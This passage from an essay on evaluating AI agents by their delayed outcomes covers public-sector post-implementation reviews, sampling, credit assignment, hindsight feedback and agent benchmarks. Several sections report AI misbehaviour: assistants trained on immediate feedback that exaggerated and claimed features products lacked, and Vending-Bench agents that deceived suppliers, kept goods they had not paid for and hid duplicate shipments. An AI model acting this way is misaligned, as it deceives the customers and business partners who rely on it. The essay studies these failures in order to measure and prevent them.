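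The second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whichever kind of solution they inherited. Random assignment makes this a fairer test than the Cursor comparison, but the experiment was small, with only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates.

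The two results are compatible because Borg and colleagues tested one added feature, while the Cursor projects accumulated code for months. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when most assistants suggested code for a developer to accept rather than completing whole tasks. A company could repeat it at modest cost by timing developers as they make a routine change to code they have never seen, written either by current agents or by people.

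### Why survival is not benefit

A high rate of change could be a sign of success, because useful code often changes soon as people extend it, while code that nobody uses can go unchanged for years. Sawada and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that later changes to files created by agents most often extended features, while changes to files created by humans most often fixed bugs.

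| | Rarely changed | Often changed |
|---|---|---|
| Used | It works and needs little upkeep | People are building on it, or they keep repairing it |
| Unused | Nobody has noticed whether it works | The company is paying to maintain something it doesn't need |

Survival figures alone can't separate the rows of this table or distinguish building from repair, so the company also needs a measure of use and a reason for each change. For software, it can use server logs to measure how often customers use a feature, and developers can choose a reason from a short list whenever they change the feature's code. Even deletion can be harmless. For example, a script that moves records from an old database to a new one is no longer needed once the records have arrived.

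Use also affects how many mistakes people find. Suppose the 100 most popular help pages receive 18,000 of the 20,000 monthly visits, and the other 300 receive 2,000. A popular page then averages 180 visits a month and an unpopular one about seven, so readers have many more chances to spot a mistake on a popular page. If the editor corrects mistakes on 20 of the popular pages and 6 of the others in six months, the difference between 20% and 2% doesn't by itself show that the agent wrote the unpopular pages more accurately.

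The editor can test this by randomly choosing 50 popular and 50 unpopular pages and checking the versions the agent delivered. If about a fifth of each group cont
ain a mistake, the unpopular pages were no more accurate than the popular ones, and dozens of unpopular pages are still wrong.

### Reports, analyses and business processes

The same method can work outside software if the company decides at delivery what it will count. The table gives some possible signs for other kinds of work.

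| Work | Sign of use | Change that suggests trouble | Change that suggests value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone cites it in a decision | The company corrects it, or pays for the same research again | A team updates it with new figures |
| Data analysis | Colleagues reuse its results | Another analyst can't reproduce a figure | An analyst extends it to another region |
| Business process, such as approving invoices | Share of invoices that go through it | Staff override it or return to the old process | Staff send new kinds of invoice through it |
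| Help page | Readers open it and solve their problem | The editor corrects a mistake | The editor adds a related problem |

Time to first use is a better measure for reports than the one used for code, because people rarely edit a report after delivery, and a report written for a decision in March may have no further use in April. If agents write 50 reports and colleagues cite 20 of them in decisions within 30 days, the Kaplan-Meier curve is at 0.6 on day 30, meaning that 60% are still unused. A faster fall is therefore better. Opening a file is too weak a sign to count as use, because someone may open a report, find it unhelpful and close it.

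For an analysis, the company could ask a second analyst to reproduce a random sample of results after three months. Waiting for complaints would mostly find errors in the analyses people rely on, as it did with the help pages. A business process leaves more evidence, because it handles many cases and staff often record exceptions. But if staff are supposed to use the new process, they may quietly keep their own spreadsheet while the logs show full use. To find this out, someone has to watch them work or ask them.

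Failures can cluster here too. If a supplier changes its invoice format and the agent's process rejects 300 invoices as a result, the company has found one problem. A change to the company's prices may make 40 help pages wrong on the same day. Those errors are weak evidence of how well the agent wrote the pages, but they show how much upkeep the pages need.

Every item needs a label at delivery that lists the date, the agent and its model, the brief, and the person who approved it. A company can record these details directly, while researchers who study open-source code have to guess much of this from account names and messages, and sometimes guess wrong. The company should also label comparable work by its staff, because a 20% correction rate for an agent's pages is hard to interpret without the rate for pages that people wrote.

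## Review the work after a period of use

The editor could log every visit and correction for a year without anyone deciding whether the new help pages were worth £30,000. A post-implementation review is a planned check, after a period of use, on whether the work produced its intended benefits and why. Governments review roads, regulations and other large projects this way. The best of these reviews are a good model for agent work, but many happen late or never, and others lead to no action.

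### How official reviews work

The British government has separate manuals for the decisions before a project and the evaluation after it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, updated 2026) covers appraisal, in which officials compare the costs and benefits of several options before choosing one. The Treasury made it much shorter in February 2026 and removed "evaluation" from its subtitle. It deals mainly with the early stages of a policy, as the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains. For the later stages, officials use the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), which says every policy, programme and project should be evaluated in proportion to its size.

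The Magenta Book also separates benefits management, which tracks an expected change and tries to make it happen, from evaluation, which examines what caused the change. For the help pages, a reviewer who only tracked calls would credit the agent with the whole fall in calls.

The table compares three British schemes and a Norwegian one.

| What officials review | When | Who carries out the review |
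|---|---|---|
| UK regulations with a legal duty to review | By the fifth anniversary | The department responsible; an independent committee scrutinises some reviews |
| England's major road schemes | Three years after opening (formerly one and five) | An evaluation group inside the roads company |
| Local transport schemes in England | One and five years after opening | The local authority that built the scheme |
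| Norway's large state projects | After several years of use | A university research programme, or consultants it hires |

### When to hold the review and who should judge

National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, used to evaluate projects one year and five years after they opened. At one year there was often too little data to draw significant conclusions, and five years was a long time to wait. Its *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026) therefore replaces both studies with a single one at three years.

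The right date for a review depends on when the benefit is due, however quickly the agent finished the work. The help pages have a target for month 12, so their review belongs in that month. Checking a saving on hosting requires a full year of bills. The review of a report that informed a decision in March can wait until the company knows how the decision turned out. By then the agent's model may be out of date, so the company will often learn more about the brief, the choice of job and the handover to staff than about which model to use next.

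At National Highways, the project team writes the evaluation plan before the work starts, and a separate group carries out the evaluation. The official responsible for the spending still has to make sure the evaluation happens. This is a sensible division, although the company is assessing its own roads. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), provides some outside scrutiny and reports publicly on the results.

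A company can copy this arrangement on a small scale. The person who deployed the agent supplies the records and answers questions, but someone else judges the result. The judge shouldn't be the benefit owner, who promised the saving. Someone from finance or another department could do it in a few days. A model can help by sorting logs or counting corrections, but it should not be the model that did the work, because that model may repeat its mistakes.

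### Records to keep from the start

The roads company collected its baseline data and forecasts before construction, according to its *POPE Meta Insight Paper 2019* (2019), published under its former name, Highways England. The Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) reports that the new Magenta Book also recommends registering an evaluation's methods in advance. An evaluator who has named the measure and the comparison beforehand can't quietly switch to more flattering ones after seeing the results.

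Agents record their own work in more detail than most people do, but those records are useful only if the company keeps them until the review.

| Record | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Benefit profile, with the baseline and forecast | Compare the result with what the company expected |
| Alternatives the company considered, with prices | Judge whether something cheaper would have worked |
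| The brief and any later instructions | Tell a badly chosen task from a badly done one |
| Model version, settings and tools | Decide which later jobs the findings apply to |
| Log of the agent's actions | Find where a mistake began |
| The version the agent delivered, and every human edit since | Separate the agent's work from the editor's |
| The task grade, and who or what gave it | Check whether good grades predict benefits |
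| All costs, including staff time | Work out what the job really cost |

Once the editor has corrected a page, the live website no longer shows the version the agent delivered, and a reviewer who reads it will credit the agent with the editor's work. Logs can contain customers' personal details, so the company should remove these details where it can, restrict access to the logs and set a date after the review for deleting them.

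### What to ask

The Magenta Book's post-project questions cover effects, costs, unintended consequences and lessons, and for agent work they reduce to five.

1. Did the work produce the benefit? Compare the result with what would have happened anyway, and then with the forecast.

2. Who gained and who lost? An average can conceal a group that is worse off, so ask people in each group as well as checking the figures.

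3. What did it cost? Include the time staff spent on briefing, checking and correcting the agent, and the cost of upkeep. The agent's own running costs may be the smallest item.

4. What else changed? Look for effects that nobody listed in the profile, both good and bad.

5. Would something cheaper have worked? Consider a smaller job, a simpler tool, a person, and leaving things as they were.

If the benefit fell short, the reviewer should also find out which part of the forecast was wrong. National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* separates two causes of low traffic on a new road. Either traffic would have been lower than forecast even without the road, perhaps because of a recession, or the forecast was too optimistic about the road itself. The help-page company made both mistakes. It expected 22,000 calls a month without the new pages, but there would have been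 20,000. It also expected the pages to prevent 3,300 calls a month, but they prevented 800.

### What the review can decide

After a review, ministers can retain, amend, repeal or replace a regulation, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025). A company can likewise keep, correct, withdraw or replace an agent's work. It also has to decide whether to give the agent more jobs of the same kind.

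The review may support keeping the help pages but not paying for another set. The company can't recover the £30,000 it spent on the pages, so it should keep them if they are worth more than their upkeep. It should pay for another set only if the benefit would justify the whole cost.

The Regulatory Policy Committee has seen many cases in which no one followed up a review's well-supported recommendation to amend a regulation. In *From review to reform* (2026), it asks that each recommendation for change come with an owner, an action plan, a timetable, a named team or official, and a way to track progress. That would help when officials forget, but it would do less about politicians gaining more from new policies than from revising old ones, a problem that a reader, Maureen Treadwell, raised in a comment on the post. Managers may have a similar incentive to favour new uses for agents over revising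 existing ones.

### What reviews of roads have found

In February 2026 the government published 16 evaluations of smart motorways, on which electronic signs vary the speed limit and the hard shoulder can carry traffic. Eleven were five-year studies. According to ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, eight of the 11 schemes are not on track to deliver the value for money planners expected, and six are falling short on journey times. But of the 12 schemes with a three- or five-year study, ten are delivering the expected safety improvements and two are partly delivering them.

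The campaign group Transport Action Network puts the total benefits of the 16 schemes at less than £2 billion, which it says is less than the roads cost to build. The forecast was £10 billion. National Highways attributes part of the shortfall to traffic growing more slowly than expected, which its *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running five-year post-opening project evaluation* attributes to the 2008 financial crisis and lower population growth. That is a fair explanation for some of the shortfall, since a wider road saves less time when fewer people drive on it. But the planners used the same forecasts to choose these schemes, so the explanation doesn't make them a better investment.

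The reports also came too late to be of much use for correcting early problems. The roads had opened between October 2013 and January 2018, so even the four one-year studies appeared at least eight years after opening.

Local transport schemes show a smaller shortfall. The Department for Transport's *Local Authority Major Schemes Meta-evaluation report 2025* (2026) covers 36 schemes costing £1.96 billion. Authorities supplied figures on value for money after opening for ten of them, though the rules required such an assessment for only 16. For those ten, the median ratio of benefits to costs fell from a forecast of 6.4 to 5.2, mainly because the business cases had overestimated the benefits. That return is still excellent, but authorities with disappointing schemes may have been less likely to supply the figures.

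Most of the 36 did not estimate what would have happened without the scheme. About 69% of the 32 reports on local economies described positive trends, such as more jobs or housing. The department rightly declines to credit the schemes with all of this, because some of the growth might have happened anyway or moved from nearby areas.

### How often reviews happen

In April 2025, UK departments had 85 overdue reviews of regulations, more than 40% of them on transport, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The committee had published a league table of the departments furthest behind and obtained promises from their most senior officials. The publicity seems to have helped at first, and by December the backlog was down to 47. It was still 47 in May 2026, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation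 reviews* (2026), partly because departments have to complete newly due reviews as well as old ones.

Officials also submit far more analysis before a decision than after it. The Regulatory Policy Committee received 140 assessments of proposed regulations and 30 reviews of existing ones from the start of 2021 to February 2025, according to its report *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025). This comparison exaggerates how much officials neglect reviews, because most regulations proposed in those years were not yet due for one.

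The best official figures on major projects count evaluation plans, not completed evaluations. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) examined 227 projects costing £834 billion in total. It found that 63% had some kind of evaluation plan and 34% had a good one. Good plans were most common in infrastructure and construction (68%) and rarer in information technology (23%) and military projects (2%). Only 17% of all projects had a good plan for assessing value for money.

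That is a large improvement on 2019, when 8% of projects had good plans. Moore (2025), of the task force, notes that the review itself contributed to the rise, presumably because teams wrote plans once somebody asked to see them. Every major project now requires evaluation, and officials have to report on it each quarter. The Evaluation Task Force promises the next full count by March 2028 in its *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026).

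Interviews with project teams suggest that some evaluations are missing because teams started planning too late to collect the data they needed. Other teams lacked money or skilled staff, or had senior managers who regarded evaluation as a "luxury". The Magenta Book adds that the organisation delivering a programme may exist only as long as the programme does, and that people are easier to interview while it is running. Fear of bad news probably matters too, since a manager who promised £19,800 a month has little to gain from a report showing £4,800, but people are unlikely to admit this fear to an interviewer.

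A company can deal with most of this before the agent starts by collecting the baseline, putting the review in someone's calendar, and setting aside a few days of that person's time. Making bad news welcome is harder, but it may help to judge managers on whether they hold the review and act on it, as well as on whether the work met its forecast.

### A Norwegian navy ship, at delivery and five years later

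HNoMS Maud is the Norwegian navy's largest ship. It supplies other ships with fuel, food and ammunition at sea, and has a small hospital on board. Parliament approved it in 2009, and the navy hoped to have it in service during 2013. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the South Korean shipbuilder DSME won the contract in June 2013, for 1.32 billion kroner. Delivery was due in September 2016, but the shipbuilder ran into financial trouble and gave the ship low priority. Norway had agreed to pay most of the price early, so it had little leverage.

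A review at delivery would have been very critical. Norway took over the ship in 2018, two years late, and in 2019 the authorities banned it from sailing. Inspectors found deteriorated medical equipment and a backlog of maintenance from the ship's years at the shipyard. The shipyard's maintenance records were unavailable, and nobody had transferred other records to the navy's new system. The ship's main equipment for transferring fuel failed during an exercise in 2020. The crew first used a working rig to resupply another ship in February 2021.

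*Evaluering av Nytt logistikk- og støttefartøy (KNM Maud)* (Welde, Volden and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable verdict five years after the ship was delivered. It used the same six criteria as Norway's other evaluations, with 6 as the top score.

| Criterion | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4 | Late and with lasting faults, but good control of costs |
| Effectiveness | 4 | Supports frigates and allies well; little other use so far |
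| Other impacts | 5 | Probably strengthened Norway's standing in NATO |
| Relevance | 4 | Valuable to allies, less so to a small ocean-going navy |
| Sustainability | 4 | Depends on the size of future warships and on running costs |
| Benefit-cost efficiency | 4 | Cheap compared with recent British and American supply ships |

By then the ship had completed two successful deployments with NATO, despite a week in an English port for repairs. The project had begun partly because of NATO's needs, but none of its formal goals mentioned NATO. A reviewer who checked only those goals would have missed the ship's most valuable use.

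Welde and colleagues asked whether Norway would build the ship today and answered "perhaps not", but they thought it was useful now that Norway had it. They couldn't say whether another option would have been better, because the navy had compared only variants of the same idea. They also found that the navy now plans to use the ship very differently than it first intended, which will make it far more expensive to run. Parliament had considered only the purchase price when it approved the project.

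The verdict relies on documents, a visit to the ship and nine interviews, four of them with people from the project organisation. The evaluators did not speak to the army, the air force or the civilian emergency services, which the ship was also meant to support. The reasons given for the five scores of 4 are more informative than the scores themselves. *Evaluating defence projects* (Welde, Engebø and colleagues, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion, that the construction problems seem to be over and the ship suits NATO's needs, but its value to Norway's own small navy is open to question.

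Such evaluations are rare in defence. By mid-2023, more than 40 Norwegian defence projects had been through outside checks before approval, and over half were in use. Welde and Volden's programme had previously evaluated only three defence projects, partly because much of the information is secret.

### Which agent jobs to review

Norway can't review every project in depth, and a company whose agents finish 1,000 jobs a year can't review every job that way either. Reviewing only the jobs that people complain about helps to fix those jobs, but it doesn't show how often agents fail or why the successful jobs succeeded.

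The company should therefore review a random sample as well. If it picks 60 of the 1,000 jobs and finds that six produced no benefit, its best estimate is that 10% of all jobs produced none, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 20%. A sample of this size is good for finding common problems, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the company finds no harmful jobs among the 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, or 50 jobs a year.

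Because some jobs matter more than others, the company could review its 20 most expensive jobs and a random 60 of the other 980, then weight the results by the size of each group. If 5 of the 20 and 6 of the 60 produced no benefit, the estimate for the whole year is 5 + 980 × 6/60, or 103 of the 1,000 jobs. Combining the samples without weighting would give 11 out of 80, or about 138 in 1,000, because expensive jobs are overrepresented. The company should leave complaints out of this calculation and use them to look for causes.

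Someone other than the teams that deployed the agents should draw the sample of jobs. If a sampled job's records are missing, the company shouldn't substitute another job, because poor record-keeping may go with poor work. The reviewer should report how many of the sampled jobs they couldn't assess.

### The help pages at month 12

The company asks a finance manager who had no part in the rewrite to review the new pages. The manager starts with the accounts.

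| | Planned for month 12 | Found in months 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls prevented a month | 3,300 | 800 |
| Saving a month | £19,800 | £4,800 |
| Saving after upkeep | £17,800 | £2,800 |
| Time to recover £30,000 at that rate | 1.7 months | 10.7 months |
| Monthly cancellation rate | No higher than the year before | Unchanged |

The pages achieved about a quarter of the planned reduction in calls, and the holdout comparison leaves some doubt about whether they save anything after upkeep. Upkeep was a small item in the plan but now uses more than 40% of the saving.

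The payback times are based on the pages having their full effect from the first day. In the plan, the saving built up evenly and repaid the cost in month 7. If the real saving also built up evenly, the company has recovered only £7,200 after upkeep and will not recover the rest until month 21. The manager should add up the holdout results for all 12 months before telling anyone that the pages have paid for themselves.

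To find out who gained, the manager surveys customers who opened a help page and did not call. The survey includes the holdout group, because some customers gave up on the old pages too. The answers suggest that about 500 of the 800 calls were prevented because customers solved their problem, and about 300 because customers gave up. Those 300 calls account for £1,800 of the monthly saving. The customers who gave up may have been harmed even though the cancellation rate didn't change.

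The survey also shows that the company's guess was far too high. It had expected half of the callers with a solvable problem to use a page instead. There were 6,600 such calls a month before the rewrite, so the 500 customers who solved their problem represent about 8%.

Rewriting only the 100 most popular pages, which receive 90% of the visits, would probably have been better value. If costs are proportional to the number of pages and savings to the number of visits, this would have cost £7,500, plus £500 a month for upkeep. It would have prevented 720 calls a month and saved £3,820 a month after upkeep, enough to repay the cost in two months. The real figures would differ, since some pages are harder to write and some problems are more likely to lead to a call, but the advantage is large enough to change how the company orders the next set.

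The manager recommends keeping the pages and putting the contact button back at the top. If the 300 customers who gave up call instead, the saving falls to £3,000 a month, or £1,000 after upkeep. That is a poor return on the £30,000 already spent, but the pages still save more than they cost to maintain. The company accepts the recommendation and agrees on four actions.

| Action | Person responsible | Deadline | Check |
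|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the contact button on every page | Head of customer retention | Two weeks | A test reader finds the number within ten seconds |
| Check the 300 least-read pages; correct or remove those with mistakes | Editor | Month 15 | A colleague checks a random 30 |
| Limit the next rewrite to the 100 most popular pages of another product, and forecast that 8% of callers with a solvable problem will switch | Head of customer support | Before the agent starts | Finance approves the benefit profile |
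| Keep the holdout group and review the pages again | Finance manager | Month 18 | Compare calls over six months |

The head of customer retention is responsible for the button because the head of customer support has a target for reducing calls. Once the button is back, both groups will have it, so any remaining difference in calls will come mainly from the text of the pages. The second comparison needs six months because an effect of 500 calls is harder to distinguish from chance than one of 800. Maintaining the pages costs as much as handling 333 calls, so if they prevent fewer than that, the company will maintain only the most popular ones and remove the rest.

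## Grade, train and pay agents when results arrive late

When the company reviewed its help pages in month 12, the model that wrote them was already a year old. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and will have grown 32-fold by the second review in month 18. Few companies would still choose the old model for a new job by then, so a verdict on it comes too late to be of much use.

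The growth rate is more reliable than most figures about AI. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. But the rate applies to METR's tasks, and models may improve more slowly at ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, a year-old finding about a model is less out of date than tenfold yearly growth suggests.

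### What still applies to the next model

The help-page company learned mostly about its customers. Only 8% of callers with a solvable problem used a page to solve it, 100 pages received 90% of the visits, and some people gave up when the contact link was hard to find. These findings will probably hold when a better model rewrites the pages, because it will be writing for the same customers. They could change if, for example, customers start asking a general chatbot instead of opening help pages.

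Limits on how much work people can do also tend to remain after a model is replaced. If the editor can check 40 pages a week, checking 400 pages takes ten weeks, however quickly an agent writes them.

The company also knows that the self-service rate overestimated the number of prevented calls by a factor of 2.5. It shouldn't simply divide the next forecast by 2.5, because the hidden contact link caused the error. If the next set keeps the link at the top, the old relationship may hold again.

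The old model's error rate is the finding least likely to apply to the new model. Suppose the old model left mistakes on 20 of 100 pages. The company can have the new model rewrite 50 pages as a trial and ask the editor to check them. If 3 contain mistakes, the rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%, which is good evidence of an improvement. But some errors may persist because they come from the brief or the harness. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness.

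The editor can check 50 pages in just over a week, while the findings about customers took a year. What the editor learns from those checks goes out of date sooner but is also quicker to replace, so a company can keep using late reviews even though it changes models several times a year.

### A provisional grade with set revision dates

The company has to make decisions before month 12, so it needs a provisional grade at delivery. This grade includes the estimated benefit, the evidence for it, the decisions the estimate is good enough for, and the date of the next revision. The company records the task grade separately beside it. For the help pages, the record could look like this.

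| When | Evidence | Calls prevented a month | What the company can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The pages pass the checklist; the target relies partly on a guess | 3,300 | Publish the pages, but keep the old ones for the holdout group |
| First weeks | The self-service rate is 10 points higher | 2,000 | Leave the pages up; try a few pages for another product |
| Month 12 | Holdout comparison and customer survey | 800, probably between 300 and 1,300 | Restore the contact button; limit the next rewrite |
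| Month 18 | Second holdout comparison | About 500 expected | Maintain every page, or only the popular ones |

An early grade is good enough for decisions that are easy to reverse. The company can take the pages down in an afternoon, but it can't recover what it spends on a second rewrite. If it had ordered three more full sets because of the forecast of 2,000, and they had performed like the first, it would have spent £90,000 on pages that take nearly 11 months to repay their cost instead of the expected three.

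The company should set the revision dates in advance, because otherwise someone will revise the grade when the results look good. If the pages had no effect and the company tested each month separately at the usual 5% level, there would be a 26% chance that at least one month in the first year showed a significant improvement. A manager free to choose the month could report that one.

The company should also keep every earlier version of the grade. If it overwrites the 2,000 with 800, nobody can later work out how far its early forecasts tend to miss, or in which direction.

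### Credit assignment over a long delay

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve the reward. If the only reward comes at the end of the run, the simplest methods give every action the same credit. An agent that earned a high reward after writing clear instructions for restarting a router and hiding the contact link would learn to do both again.

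A rough calculation shows why long tasks make this harder. Suppose a task contains *K* decisions that matter equally, and the agent varies each of them at random from one run to the next. Each decision then explains 1/*K* of the variation in the results, so its correlation with the result is 1/√*K*. In *n* runs, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 1/√*n*. For one decision's effect to be twice that size,

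1/√*K* = 2/√*n*, so *n* = 4*K*

A task with 10 such decisions needs about 40 runs, and a task with 1,000 needs about 4,000. Real training methods need fewer runs because they apply what they learn about one decision to similar ones. But they still need many results, and a company that rewrites its help pages annually gets only one result a year.

By the time a delayed reward arrives, developers may have stopped training the model that earned it. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

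Developers can reward individual steps instead of waiting for the result, but Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation could then share a bias. If both the step rewards and the evaluator favour clearly organised pages, an agent that writes clear but wrong pages will score well in both. Calls to the support desk don't have that bias, so even a few of these late results are a valuable check on the step rewards.

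Dividing a late result into smaller ones also helps. Support staff already record why customers call, so the company could compare calls about each page's topic between the holdout group and everyone else. It would then have 400 noisier results instead of one for the whole rewrite, and could use them to learn what the successful pages have in common.

Most companies that use agents don't train models, but they can still use a late result by changing the brief or the checklist. An instruction to keep the contact button at the top of every page will also work with next year's model.

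### Feedback after simulated consequences

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People usually give this feedback before they have seen the consequences of an answer, so they have to predict them, and the answer can influence the prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A second model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees this simulation before giving feedback.

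Their main test was a shopping assistant. The customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products. The assistant can see each product's full details, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

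A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 therefore scores 0.67.

During training, a large language model (Llama-3.1-70B) played the customer and supplied the feedback. A small assistant trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. It had learned to exaggerate. In one example, an assistant trained this way told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, the average rating fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

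Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use one of two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
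| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who used only the first rating would have judged the assistants equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, that rating did not correlate significantly with how well the customer did.

The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. True utility was 0.18 when the large model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when the small assistant's own model did. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading anyone.

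This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the consequences were unusually easy to simulate. The product details already included whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulation of the help pages' effects would need to include the customers who find the telephone number on their next bill and call in the second week. If it counted everyone who doesn't call within seven days as having solved the problem, training on its results would reward the same false successes that misled the company. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for long processes with many stages.

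A simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues add up the user's rewards over time, multiplying by another factor of γ, slightly below 1, for each period so that later rewards count for less. If the same reward could arrive in every period, the share of the total value still to come after period *N* is γ^(*N*+1). With monthly periods, about 25% of the value is still to come after month 12 if γ = 0.9, and about 88% if γ = 0.99. A one-year simulation may be long enough for a shopper, but it covers little of the value of software that a company expects to use for ten years.

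When consequences arrive quickly, a company can skip the simulation and ask customers a week later whether their problem stayed solved, using those answers instead of the ratings they gave at the time.

### Paying the seller by result

Some companies that sell customer-service agents charge for each problem the agent solves. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 for each "resolution" by its agent, Fin. According to its documentation, a conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, which Intercom called an assumed resolution. Assumed resolutions can include customers who gave up, though silence is a reasonable sign of success because few people return to thank a chatbot.

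This can be expensive, as the help-page example shows. Suppose a seller runs the pages for £1 per resolution, and counts a help visit as resolved if no call follows within seven days. If the new pages raise the self-service rate from 60% to 70% of 20,000 monthly visits, the seller charges £14,000 for 14,000 resolutions. The pages prevent 800 calls, which saves the company £4,800. Of the 14,000 visits the company pays for, 12,000 would have ended without a call on the old pages too, and 1,200 led to a call after the seven days. The other 800 account for the prevented calls. In 500 of these visits the customer solved the problem, and in 300 the customer gave up.

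The company could reduce the false successes by surveying a random sample of silent customers and paying only for the share who solved their problem. A sample of 200 would measure that share to within about seven percentage points, although people who gave up may be less willing to answer. The company would still be paying for customers who would have solved their problem with the old pages. To exclude them, it has to pay only for the improvement in that share over a holdout group that keeps the old pages.

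Staged payment suits a large, one-off job better. The company could pay the £30,000 for the rewrite in three parts. The last column is for a case where a fifth of the pages contained mistakes.

| When | Most the seller can earn | Condition | Paid for the help pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | £15,000 | Every page passes the checklist | £15,000 |
| Month 3 | £5,000 | No more than 10% of a random 50 pages contain mistakes | £0 |
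| Month 12 | £10,000 | In proportion to calls prevented, with the full amount at 3,300 | £2,424 |

The company would pay £17,424. At a saving of £2,800 a month after upkeep, it would recover that in a little over six months instead of nearly 11. The seller would also have a reason to ask, before starting, whether anyone had checked that half of the callers would use a page.

But the seller would carry risks it can't control. The holdout comparison allows for a quiet season or a fix to the router, but it doesn't protect the seller if the web team forgets to redirect the old links or the company stops paying for upkeep. Chance could also put the final payment anywhere from £909 to £3,939, given the range of 300 to 1,300 calls. A sensible seller will charge more to take on these risks, and a small one may not be able to wait a year for its money.

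The contract can share these risks by listing the company's tasks and deadlines and setting a fixed payment to the seller if the company misses them. Someone independent should count the calls, because the company saves money when the count is low. The seller has an incentive to prevent calls by hiding the telephone number, so the last payment should also depend on the contact button staying in place and cancellations staying within their limit. If arranging all this costs more than the £10,000 at stake, a fixed price and a small trial are better.

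### A simulated year with a vending machine

A simulation can compress a year into a much shorter test, so developers can see long-term results while the model is still current. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, the agent's score is the money in its account at the end of the year.

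Each step is easy, but an agent has to stay consistent over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops, and rarely recovered. A benchmark of short tasks could easily miss this weakness.

Recent models do much better. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Claude Opus 5 $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

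The balance is closer to an owner's benefit than a checklist is, but it leaves out the effects on everyone else. Andon Labs found that all three newly tested models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The agent keeps the gain if a simulated supplier never finds out, whereas a real supplier could sue the owner. The balance also excludes what the business is worth after the last day, including stock in the storeroom and good relationships with suppliers.

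### The same idea with real money

Real customers were much harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents thought up and ran 15 real businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five of the businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help.

| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
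|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. A new business pays for its website and advertising before customers arrive, and few human founders make a profit in their first three days. Ranking agents by profit after three days therefore favours an agent that does almost nothing, and is weak evidence of which model would be ahead after a year.

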